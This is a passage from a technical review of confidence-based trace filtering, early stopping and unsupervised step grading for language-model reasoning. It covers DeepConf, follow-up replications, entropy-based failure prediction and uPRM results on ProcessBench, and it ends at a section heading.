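Weighting alone barely changes accuracy. Over 23 combinations of model and benchmark, majority voting with 512 traces averaged 83.0%, and weighted voting averaged between 83.0% and 83.2%, depending on the score. The scores of different traces are too similar for weighting to matter much. If 55% of the traces agree on a wrong answer and the other 45% are right, the right ones need scores about 22% higher on average to win. A score of 18 against 15, a large difference on this scale, is only 20% higher.

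Fu and colleagues therefore also filter the traces before the vote, keeping the top 10% or 90% by score. With 512 traces, the 10% filter leaves about 51.

### Accuracy with complete traces

The main experiments used five open reasoning models on four mathematics competitions, and three of the models also answered the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. BRUMO25 and HMMT25 are 2025 competitions run by university students. For each problem, the researchers generated a pool of 4,096 complete traces. They drew 512 from the pool, held the vote, and repeated this 64 times with new draws. The table shows average accuracy in percent for majority voting and, after the arrow, for the top 10% of traces by tail score.

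| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO25 | HMMT25 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 86.7 → 93.3 | 82.3 → 87.4 | 93.2 → 93.3 | 69.6 → 83.9 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1 → 86.7 | 82.6 → 75.7 | 80.9 → 81.4 | 60.0 → 63.8 | 63.8 → 65.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3 → 89.4 | 80.1 → 80.2 | 93.3 → 91.2 | 63.3 → 62.9 | 72.2 → 72.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.7 → 96.7 | 95.3 → 95.9 | 87.3 → 84.6 | 89.9 → 88.2 | – |
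| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.7 → 97.4 | 97.0 → 99.9 | 86.7 → 89.4 | 92.9 → 88.9 | – |

DeepConf's best-known result is 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 2.9-point gain over majority voting is less than one problem. Repeating the experiment 64 times reduces the noise from sampling reasoning traces, but every repetition uses the same problems, so we can't tell from it how well the filter would work on others.

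Filtering raised accuracy in 16 of the 23 combinations and lowered it in six. The average gain was 1.5 points, but most of it came from DeepSeek-8B, a small model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The other four models gained about 0.4 points on average.

Filtering by confidence can lower accuracy about as much as it raises it. On HMMT25, filtering by the tail score lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%, and filtering by average confidence over the whole trace lowered it to 80.3%. On the same problems, filtering by that average raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 84.3%. Whether the most confident traces are the most accurate therefore depends on the model, and this is hard to check without the correct answers.

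Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to rare problems where confidence concentrates on a wrong answer, which they call "confidently wrong". Suppose 350 of 512 traces reach the right answer, but 30 of the 51 most confident ones agree on the same wrong one. Keeping only those 51 would change the result of the vote from right to wrong. *DeepPrune* (2025), a paper about removing redundant traces, suggests that stopping traces by confidence may also reduce the variety of answers, which voting relies on to outweigh shared mistakes.

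Keeping the top 90% avoids most of the accuracy loss seen with the top 10%, but it also gives up most of the gain. With the lowest-window score, keeping the top 90% changed accuracy on the four competitions by −0.2 to +0.7 points compared with majority voting, with an average of +0.2. Keeping the top 10% changed it by −4.7 to +9.4 points, with an average of +1.2.

### Stopping a trace while the model writes

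The filter so far needs complete traces, so it saves no computation. The online version of DeepConf works as follows for each question:

1. The model writes 16 complete warm-up traces, and the program computes the lowest-window score of each.
2. The program sets a threshold from these scores. In the strict version, DeepConf-low, only the top 10% of the warm-up traces pass it. In DeepConf-high, 90% pass.
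3. The model writes more traces. After every token, the program computes the average of the latest window and stops the trace if it is below the threshold.
4. The traces that finish vote with weights, along with the warm-up traces that passed.
5. Sampling ends when one answer has at least 95% of the total weight or when the number of traces reaches a limit, such as 512.

The threshold comes from traces for the same question, so the model's lower confidence on a hard question doesn't by itself cause every trace to be stopped. But the strict threshold is set by the top 10% of warm-up traces, which is only one or two traces out of 16. Even so, accuracy with 8, 16 or 32 warm-up traces was usually within one point of what the same filter achieved on complete traces.

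DeepConf's averaging window limits how early it can detect a mistake. The first full window isn't available until the model has written 2,048 tokens, and the average reacts slowly after that. If DeepConf confidence drops from 17 to 12 right after an error and stays there, the average needs about 820 more tokens to fall below a threshold of 15. Shorter windows react faster but are worse for selecting traces. When Fu and colleagues kept the top 10% of complete traces by lowest-window score, average accuracy was 84.4% with 2,048-token windows, 84.0% with 1,024 and 83.5% with 512.

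In practice, DeepConf stops traces fairly late. Judging from the token counts on AIME 2024, traces generated after the warm-up, including those that finished, averaged roughly 9,000 tokens for both models. That is about 41% of the usual length for DeepSeek-8B and 69% for Qwen3-32B.

The opening of a trace seems to contain little that would help DeepConf decide earlier whether to stop it. Keeping the 10% of traces with the highest average confidence over their first tenth gave 81.9% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for majority voting. Fu and colleagues explain that early tokens mostly restate the problem and explore plans, which fits Zhou and colleagues' results on short openings. DeepConf therefore responds to an early mistake only after the mistake has lowered the model's confidence for hundreds of tokens.

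The lowest-window score may also favor short traces, whether or not they contain fewer mistakes. If each separate window has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, a trace of five windows stays above it 77% of the time, and a trace of 15 windows only 46%. This could account for part of the gain in accuracy, since choosing shorter traces improved results in work by Hassid and colleagues, which Fu and colleagues cite. Comparing DeepConf with a filter that keeps the shortest traces would show how much of the gain comes from length.

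### Saving tokens and raising accuracy

The 99.9% accuracy and the token reduction of up to 84.7% come from different experiments, although the paper's abstract reports them in one sentence. The 99.9% accuracy required 512 complete traces per problem. The 84.7% reduction comes from DeepConf-low, which used 49 million tokens instead of 323 million with the same model on the same competition. Its accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for majority voting.

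Across all 23 combinations, DeepConf-low used 44 to 85% fewer tokens than majority voting with 512 traces. Its effect on accuracy again depended on the model. Average accuracy stayed the same for the two GPT-OSS models, which used at least 73% fewer tokens on every competition. The other three models gained about two points on average, although Qwen3-8B lost 4.4 points on AIME 2025.

But only part of the saving comes from confidence. The program also stops sampling when the finished traces largely agree, and plain majority voting could use the same rule. Fu and colleagues ran some tests without this rule, so the two effects can be separated. The table shows tokens for a whole benchmark, in millions.

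| Model, benchmark and version | Majority voting | Stopping traces by confidence | Also stopping on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024, low | 355 | 151 | 78 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024, low | 200 | 140 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024, high | 200 | 194 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25, high | 409 | 368 | 278 |

In DeepConf-low, stopping on low confidence accounts for about three quarters of the saving with DeepSeek-8B and a little under half with Qwen3-32B. In DeepConf-high, stopping on agreement accounts for most of the saving. Stopping on agreement didn't lower accuracy for Qwen3-32B.

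The majority-voting baseline always generates all 512 traces, so it doesn't show how many tokens voting could save by stopping early. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that stops sampling once the leading answer is statistically unlikely to be overtaken. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science questions, the rule reached 99% of the gain from majority voting with 29% of the tokens. A fair test of DeepConf's savings would compare it with such a rule.

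DeepConf also saves much less when the budget is small, because the 16 warm-up traces always run to the end. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping on agreement cut DeepConf-low's token use by 53% when the budget was 512 traces, but by only 15% when it was 32.

*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the warm-up by using an uncertain token as a place to try alternatives, whereas DeepConf stops a trace after a long uncertain stretch. The model writes the first 2,048 tokens of one solution, always taking the most likely token. The program then finds the position with the lowest confidence, and the model samples 32 continuations from there. This used 3 to 30% fewer tokens than sampling 32 traces from the beginning, mostly with similar accuracy, though DeepSeek-8B dropped from 66.9% to 62.1% on GPQA-Diamond. A version with weighted voting and a stopping rule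 performed comparably to DeepConf.

### Tests by other researchers

Later tests with fewer traces found little or no gain in accuracy. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) sampled 128 complete traces per question from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in percent on 300 questions from each benchmark.

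| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU (science and mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Top 90% by tail score | 93.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
| Top 90% by bottom-10% score | 93.7 | 94.7 | 81.3 |
| Top 10% by tail score | 92.3 | 93.7 | 74.7 |
| Top 10% by bottom-10% score | 92.0 | 92.7 | 73.3 |

Keeping 90% of the traces changed each total by at most one question. Keeping 10% lowered accuracy everywhere, including by seven to eight points on MMLU. Liu and colleagues don't regard this result as evidence against the basic idea. They point out that the strict filter leaves only about 13 of 128 traces, compared with about 51 in the original experiments. A vote among so few traces is less reliable, even if they are somewhat better than average. Comparing this with a vote among 13 random traces would show how much of the loss comes from the small number alone.

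In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) used even smaller budgets of two, four and eight complete traces. They reduced the window to 64 tokens because their model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, writes short answers. On GSM8K with eight traces, majority voting reached 31.6%. Weighting the votes gave between 30.9% and 33.4%, depending on which score set the weights. Every filter did worse, at 19.7% to 26.6%, because keeping 10% or 25% of eight traces leaves only one or two votes to count.

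Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 was simpler and helped far more in the same experiment, raising majority voting to 41.3%. This model is much weaker than the ones DeepConf was designed for, but the result suggests that tuning the sampling settings should come before adding a confidence score.

Small budgets are only part of the problem. Iwase and colleagues measured how well DeepConf's scores rank right answers above wrong ones for the same question. They used three competitions and the olympiad-level science questions, with 64 or 128 traces per question. The table gives the within-question AUROC, averaged over the four benchmarks.

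| Model | Tail score | Bottom-10% score | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The tail score is moderately useful for four of the models. It works best on some of the competitions, with 0.73 for GPT-OSS-120B on the HMMT February 2026 contest. It is much weaker on the science questions, where it ranges from 0.49 to 0.58 across the four. Liu and colleagues also found that windows near the end of a trace are the most informative.

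The bottom-10% score is close to chance for two models and only slightly better for the two GPT-OSS models. This weakens the argument that reasoning breaks down where the model is least confident. Fu and colleagues note that confidence often drops around words like "wait" and "think again", and treat these drops as disruptions that lead to later errors. But a model also writes such words when it is about to correct a mistake, so stopping there may discard some traces that would have recovered.

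For Ministral3-14B, all three scores are well below 0.5 on average, so its wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than its right ones. A filter that keeps the most confident traces would do worse than one that keeps traces at random.

Iwase and colleagues had better results with a signal that doesn't use token probabilities. They cut each trace at three quarters of its length, had the model regenerate the rest, and gave more weight to answers that came up both times. This signal, *prefix consistency*, had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, but generating the new endings takes extra tokens.

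High confidence doesn't guarantee good reasoning, even when the answer is right. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked traces by the average probability of their least likely tokens, which is a different score from DeepConf's. They had GPT-4o-mini grade the reasoning from 0 to 100. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average grade was 85.7 in the most confident half of the traces and 88.5 in the most confident tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the average grade fell from 81.5 to 69.7 between the same two groups. Yet 79.3% of Phi's most confident traces had the right answer, slightly more than the DeepSeek model's 77.1%. The researchers found that many of these Phi traces contained a correct solution surrounded by degenerate text.

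## Predicting a wrong answer from the first few hundred tokens

DeepConf usually stops a trace only after thousands of tokens. A program could save much more computation if it could predict a wrong answer from the opening of the trace. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, report that 300 tokens can be enough. However, their evidence depends on labeled answers and on comparisons between different questions.

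### Uncertainty trace profiles

The study used five small models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and two benchmarks, GSM8K and ProntoQA, a set of short logic problems. Each model answered each question once, always taking the most likely token. At every token, the researchers computed three measures of uncertainty:

- the entropy of the prediction
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, which is largest when p is 0.5
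- an estimate, based on gradients, of how much p would change if the model's weights were slightly different

Each measure is computed for the next token and again for the answer the model eventually gave, which makes six curves per trace. Five numbers summarize each curve: its averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how well that line fits. These 30 numbers form the trace's *uncertainty trace profile*. A classifier learns to predict from the profile whether the final answer is right.

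The table compares the AUROC of a simple classifier (logistic regression) with that of self-certainty.

| Model | GSM8K: profile | GSM8K: self-certainty | ProntoQA: profile | ProntoQA: self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
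| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

On GSM8K, the profile does better than self-certainty for four models and equally well for Qwen 3. On ProntoQA, it is close to chance for two of the five. The profile has an advantage in this comparison because it combines 30 numbers and learns from correct answers, while self-certainty is a single number with no training. When the classifier used only the five features that describe the shape of the next-token entropy curve, it did no better than self-certainty on GSM8K for the two reasoning models, scoring 0.703 for the DeepSeek model and 0.723 for Qwen 3.

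To test early prediction, Grünefeld and colleagues computed the features from only the beginning of each trace. The best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.801 with the first 300 tokens, almost as high as with full traces. But 300 tokens may not be early for such easy problems. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) describes a sample of 50 GSM8K solutions by a larger Qwen 2.5 model. Every solution was complete within 600 tokens, so token 300 would be at least halfway through each one.

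Correct traces had lower uncertainty than wrong ones by most measures, including in the first quarter of the trace, and their uncertainty fell more steeply. According to the paper's abstract, the fall is also less linear in correct traces. This is true of the reasoning models, but in Llama 3.1 the fall is more linear in correct traces than in wrong ones.

Unlike the other measures, the gradient-based uncertainty about the final answer was lower when that answer was wrong. Grünefeld and colleagues think this is because the wrong answers were closer to the models' training data, even though the steps leading to them were less familiar.

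### Hard questions or bad traces?

Each question has only one trace, so the high AUROC may just mean that the classifier recognizes hard questions. That wouldn't help it decide which of several traces for the same question to stop.

The opening of a response contains information about the problem's difficulty. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) compares several ways to estimate difficulty, using another model's ratings as the standard. The researchers randomly perturbed the model's weights, then computed the loss on the first 100 tokens of the response, a measure of how improbable those tokens are under the model. This loss matched the ratings better than response length or the loss over longer stretches did. Zhou and colleagues' results on short openings are consistent with this.

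Testing whether high entropy reflects a wrong answer or only a hard question requires several answers to each question. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each MATH500 problem. The model gave both right and wrong answers to 463 of the 500 problems. On 88% of these, the wrong answers had higher average entropy than the right ones, and the median increase was 84%. Entropy over a complete response therefore reflects more than the question's difficulty.

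The 88% result doesn't show that the openings differ. It also compares the average entropy over all wrong answers to a problem with the average over all right ones, and longer answers count for more. One long, garbled response can raise the average for the whole wrong group, so 88% isn't the chance that entropy would pick the right answer from a pair.

### Training on agreement instead of correct answers

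Grünefeld's method takes its uncertainty signal from the generating model, but its verifier is supervised. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each combination of model and benchmark, using traces already marked right or wrong. Someone with a new kind of task and no answer key couldn't train one.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, replace the answer key with the model's agreement with itself. The simplest version of their method works as follows:

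1. The model answers each of a few hundred unlabeled questions twice.
2. The program records a confidence score for the first answer, such as its average token probability, and whether the second answer agrees with it.
3. It fits a step function that never decreases (isotonic regression) from the score to the rate of agreement.
4. For a new question, the model answers once, and the program converts that answer's score into a probability.

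If the second answer agrees with the first 60% of the time when the first has a score near 0.9, a new answer with a score of 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.6. One comparison is weak evidence about a single question, but averaging over many questions with similar scores gives a good estimate of how often the model would repeat its answer.

A second version first learns a better score by training a small classifier to predict agreement from the model's internal activations at the last token. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and benchmark, drawn from nine reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and general questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

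| Method | Answers per new question | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, recalibrated by agreement | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Score learned from agreement | 1 | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Score learned from correct answers | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Recalibration removes most of the overconfidence but barely changes the ranking of answers, as expected from a function that never decreases. The learned score in the table used five answers per training question and ranks answers nearly as well as a score trained on the answer key. Asking the model 100 times still gives a much better ranking.

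The calibration can also fail on new material. When the questions came from a different mathematics benchmark than the one used for calibration, recalibrated token probability had a larger error than raw token probability (0.140 against 0.101). The learned score had a smaller error than both, at 0.095.

Agreement can't reveal an error the model repeats. If a model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, the method learns to report about 0.9 confidence in that answer. Zollo and colleagues also score complete answers, so they don't show whether the approach works after 300 tokens. In principle, one could train a predictor on features from an early window with agreement as the target, which would remove the need for labels in Grünefeld's method. The predictor would probably still reflect question difficulty, because each training question contributes one scored answer.

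### Committed failures and persistent uncertainty

Grünefeld's predictions improved as the traces got longer. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Language Models Fail* that longer traces don't always help. In what they call a *committed failure*, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and the later tokens only make the failure harder to detect. In *persistent uncertainty*, signs of trouble accumulate throughout, so the full trace predicts failure best.

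Thoria and colleagues compute five measures at each token, including entropy and margin, and take the average and maximum of each over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. A classifier trained on labeled answers predicts failure from these ten numbers, and another predicts it from the full trace. They compare the classifiers by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged answers that are wrong, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate. If any early window gives a higher PR-AUC than the full trace, they classify that model's failures on that benchmark as committed.

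The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families, and the benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Of 23 cases, 14 were committed and nine persistent. Gemma 4 31B on LiveCodeBench is one of the clearest committed cases, with a PR-AUC of 0.430 from the first 256 tokens and 0.374 from the full trace. GPT-4o's PR-AUC on MATH-500 instead rose from 0.376 with 128 tokens to 0.545 with the full trace.

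The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is weaker than these examples suggest. Across the 14 committed cases, the early window's average advantage is only 0.013, and most of the confidence intervals include zero. Thoria and colleagues classified these cases as committed because some early window did better, which largely explains why they report a positive advantage in all 14, with a very small p-value. Picking the best of up to six windows also makes a small positive difference likely by chance.

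The labels describe a model on a benchmark, not a single failure, and they can change with the benchmark, as when GPT-OSS-20B was persistent on GSM8K but committed on MATH-500. An early peak also has a simpler explanation if the opening mainly shows how hard the question is. Averaging over thousands of later tokens could then dilute that information, whether or not the model has settled on anything. This study, too, based its classification on one answer per question.

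The distinction would matter for majority voting. If a model always commits to the same wrong approach, it should keep giving the same wrong answer, which the vote would then select. A model that stays uncertain should give scattered answers, which would warn of a possible error. Thoria and colleagues tested this on GPQA-Diamond with 15 answers per question from three models, one committed (Gemma 4 31B) and two persistent (Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B).

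They first asked which questions could do without a vote. For Gemma, the 30% of questions with the most confident single traces included none of the 20 that the vote got wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same share included two of 24. A program could therefore skip the vote on many questions, though these counts are small. The features must exclude any text the model writes after its final answer. When the features included this text, the 20% of Gemma's questions that would skip the vote included seven of the 20 failures.

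Agreement among the 15 answers predicted failure far better than the uncertainty of a single trace, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42. Combining the two raised the PR-AUC by 0.026 for Gemma, 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.045 for Qwen3.5-122B. If committed failures made agreement misleading, adding uncertainty should have helped Gemma most. It helped Gemma least, though the differences between the models are too small to settle the question.

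### Where in a trace the uncertainty lies

Comparing answers to the same question keeps difficulty constant. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, sampled 64 traces for one question and looked at where the model was most uncertain in each. More of the uncertainty came early in correct traces and late in wrong ones.

To measure this, they divide a trace into uncertain and certain stretches. A high-entropy phase starts at a token whose entropy is in the top 1% for that trace and ends when two tokens in a row are in the bottom 80%. The *entropy centroid* is the average position of these phases, weighted by length and divided by the length of the trace:

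C = Σ mₙpₙ / (L · Σ mₙ)

Here mₙ is the number of tokens in phase n, pₙ is its midpoint, and L is the number of tokens in the trace. A 1,000-token trace with a 30-token phase centered on token 100 and a 10-token phase centered on token 700 has a centroid of (30 × 100 + 10 × 700) / (1,000 × 40), or 0.25. If the two phases swapped positions, the centroid would be 0.55. Among the 64 traces, the median centroid was about 0.47 for correct traces and 0.55 for wrong ones.

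The selection rule takes 32 or 64 generated answers, discards those whose centroid is far from the average (often broken or repetitive text), and returns the remaining answer with the lowest centroid. The tests covered five models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, compared with a single sampled answer. The last two columns use DeepConf's scores to pick one answer without a vote. SynLogic contains logic puzzles, and τ²-Bench tests customer-service agents that use tools.

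| Benchmark | Lowest centroid | Self-certainty | Tail score | Lowest-window score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +11.4 | +2.7 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Minerva Math | +2.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| SynLogic | +6.7 | +0.8 | +5.4 | +7.1 |
| BigCodeBench | +2.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | +2.3 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| τ²-Bench | +6.8 | −3.2 | −4.4 | −3.8 |
| Average | +5.3 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +1.3 |

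These gains are better evidence than the medians, which come from a single question. Selecting by lowest centroid beat a single answer in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and no other score did. The 11.4-point gain on AIME is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to three or four of 30 problems, and discarding the outliers changed the result by up to two.

On the three benchmarks where voting is possible, the method averages 59.4%, about the same as majority voting at 59.2%. It is therefore mainly useful for code and agent tasks, where voting is impractical.

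The centroid can't be used to stop a bad trace early, because computing it requires the length of the finished trace and the entropy of all its tokens. It also doesn't measure the overall level of uncertainty. The thresholds are percentiles within each trace, so a trace that is uncertain throughout and one that is mostly certain can have the same centroid.

### Is uncertainty at the start a bad sign?

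In Grünefeld's study, wrong traces started with more uncertainty than correct ones, while in the centroid study, traces whose uncertainty came early were more likely to be correct. These results are compatible because the first compares levels of uncertainty across questions, and the second compares the timing of uncertainty within traces for the same question. A hard question can make every trace uncertain at the start, and the traces that resolve this uncertainty are more likely to be right.

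Other studies fit this account. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, plotted entropy over the course of traces for AIME 2024 problems. In one example, entropy fell sharply after an exploratory opening in a correct trace but stayed high in a wrong trace for the same problem. Averaged over all problems, entropy also fell more sharply in correct traces. *InfoDensity* (2026) finds that correct traces end with lower entropy than wrong ones across four sets of mathematics problems. On the two harder sets, wrong traces from two Qwen-family models started with low entropy that then stayed flat or rose slightly, so low entropy at the start doesn't prove that a trace has begun well.

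Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, measured uncertainty about the answer instead of the next token. After each reasoning step, the model completed the solution five times, and Zhao computed the entropy of the five answers. Agreement among the answers after the first step barely predicted whether the trace would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.547 on 300 GSM8K problems. How the entropy changed over later steps was more informative. On the full MATH-500 benchmark, traces whose entropy never rose from one step to the next were right 63.7% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the others.

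Cochran repeated the experiment with four models on GSM8K and MATH-500. With the model Zhao used, the gap on MATH-500 was 27.5 points, close to the original 33.3. But the entropy after the last step separated right answers from wrong ones better than Zhao's criterion did in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Part of this advantage came from using the same five answers to measure entropy and to decide correctness. When Cochran instead judged correctness by the trace's own answer, in one test on MATH-500, the AUROC of the final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, still well above the 0.541 for Zhao's criterion.

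High uncertainty in the first few hundred tokens is thus mainly a sign that the question is hard. It is a good reason to sample more answers, as Zhou and colleagues did, but a poor reason to drop one trace and keep another. Better traces differ from worse ones in whether the uncertainty goes away, which a program can't determine by token 300 on a long problem.

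## Locating the first wrong step without labels

Even a reliable warning that a trace will fail doesn't show where it went wrong. If the first mistake in a ten-step solution is in step 6, a program that can locate it can keep the first five steps and have the model continue from there. With only one uncertainty score for the whole trace, the program has to keep everything or start over. Process reward models locate the mistake by grading every step, but developers usually train them on labeled steps or known final answers. Some newer methods try to locate it using what a language model already computes.

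### Why the first error matters

The standard test, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), consists of 3,400 mathematical solutions by 12 models. Experts marked the earliest error in each solution or confirmed that there was none. Only the first error counts, because it is unclear whether later steps that build on it are also errors. If a step calculates x = 2 when x is 3, for example, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give a wrong result.

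Checking the final answer is a poor substitute for checking the steps. Among solutions with correct answers, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

### Scoring possible positions

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use a language model to score each possible position of the first error. They insert a plus sign after every step before that position and a minus sign after the step at that position. At each sign, they read the probabilities of plus and minus, p⁺ and p⁻, rescaled to add up to 1. The score for a first error at step j is

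S(j) = log p₁⁺ + … + log p_{j−1}⁺ + log p_j⁻

If there is no error, every step gets a plus, and the score is the sum of all the log p⁺ terms.

A $40 shirt is 25% off, with 10% tax on the reduced price. A model writes three steps: the discount is 10, the reduced price is 40 − 10 = 20, and the total is 20 × 1.1 = 22. Suppose the scoring model's probabilities of a plus sign for the three steps are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, in that order.

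| First error | Product of probabilities | S |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | −0.62 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18 | −1.71 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18 | −1.71 |

Step 2 correctly gets the highest score. The products add up to 1, so for a single trace they form a probability distribution over the possible positions.

### Why score several traces together?

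Gadetsky and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models judge items more reliably when given several at once. They therefore put about 13 marked traces one after another in the same context and average the scores. The signs in earlier traces act as examples for later ones.

Suppose the next trace contains a similar subtraction error. The model might assign a minus label to the new error with probability 0.8 if the shirt solution has its minus label in the right place, but with probability 0.3 if the shirt solution is marked as error-free. In that case, a wrong label for one trace also lowers the scores of correct labels for others.

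The same effect can reward labels that are consistent but wrong. If every trace so far is marked as error-free, the model can follow that pattern and predict a plus regardless of the content. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the joint score favored uniform labels, with either no errors anywhere or an error in every first step. They added a penalty that applies when these two labels make up more than roughly 75% of a batch. This works only if enough of the solutions go wrong after the first step. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the penalty would apply to the true labels.

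Trying every combination of positions for 13 traces would be impractical, so the researchers trained a copy of the scoring model to propose positions with high joint scores. They used traces from PRM800K, a collection of solutions with human step labels, but ignored the labels. The trained model, uPRM, grades one trace at a time.

### How well it finds errors

The table shows results on ProcessBench. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for finding the first error in faulty solutions and one for recognizing error-free solutions. The first three rows use the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

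| Grader | Labels used in training | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus and minus probabilities, one trace at a time | None | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| uPRM | None | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Written critiques, majority of eight | None | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Final answers | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
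| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Training on the joint score adds 11 points over using the same model's probabilities directly. The largest gain among the four sets is on faulty Omni-MATH solutions, where the share of first errors found rises from 19% to 34%. The trained model still misses two thirds of these errors or assigns them to the wrong step.

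Gadetsky and colleagues compare uPRM only with the first row. In the third row, from Zheng and colleagues, the untrained model does better on all four sets when it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. That requires eight critiques per solution, so uPRM takes much less compute to run, but it hasn't exceeded what the base model can do when prompted to judge. o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, reached 87.9 with prompting alone.

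Human step labels still help. The model trained on them beats uPRM by 8 points with half as many parameters, although it started from a model specialized in mathematics.

### Guiding search with a different model

The scoring model in these tests, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, was not one of the 12 models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions. So although uPRM needs no labels, it uses a second model's knowledge, which the uncertainty scores in DeepConf and self-certainty do not.

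In the search results, the largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 14.6% with one candidate to 31.7% with 256. A tree search that used uPRM to choose among partial solutions beat majority voting by 6.9 points. But uPRM has about 14 times as many parameters as the generator, so it may simply be better at mathematics. With larger generators, majority voting was hard to beat, and the tree search did worse.

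uPRM also matched supervised models at choosing among eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. It averaged 60.1%, compared with 60.0 to 60.8% for eight published reward models and 60.0% for a version of uPRM trained on human labels. A perfect selector would have reached 69.1%.

I don't think this tie means much, because the test barely separates good graders from bad ones. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scores 26.6 on ProcessBench and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K scores 56.5, yet they reach 60.0% and 60.4% here. Gadetsky and colleagues interpret the result more favorably, concluding that a grader can be useful without locating errors precisely.

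### Reading the generator's internal states

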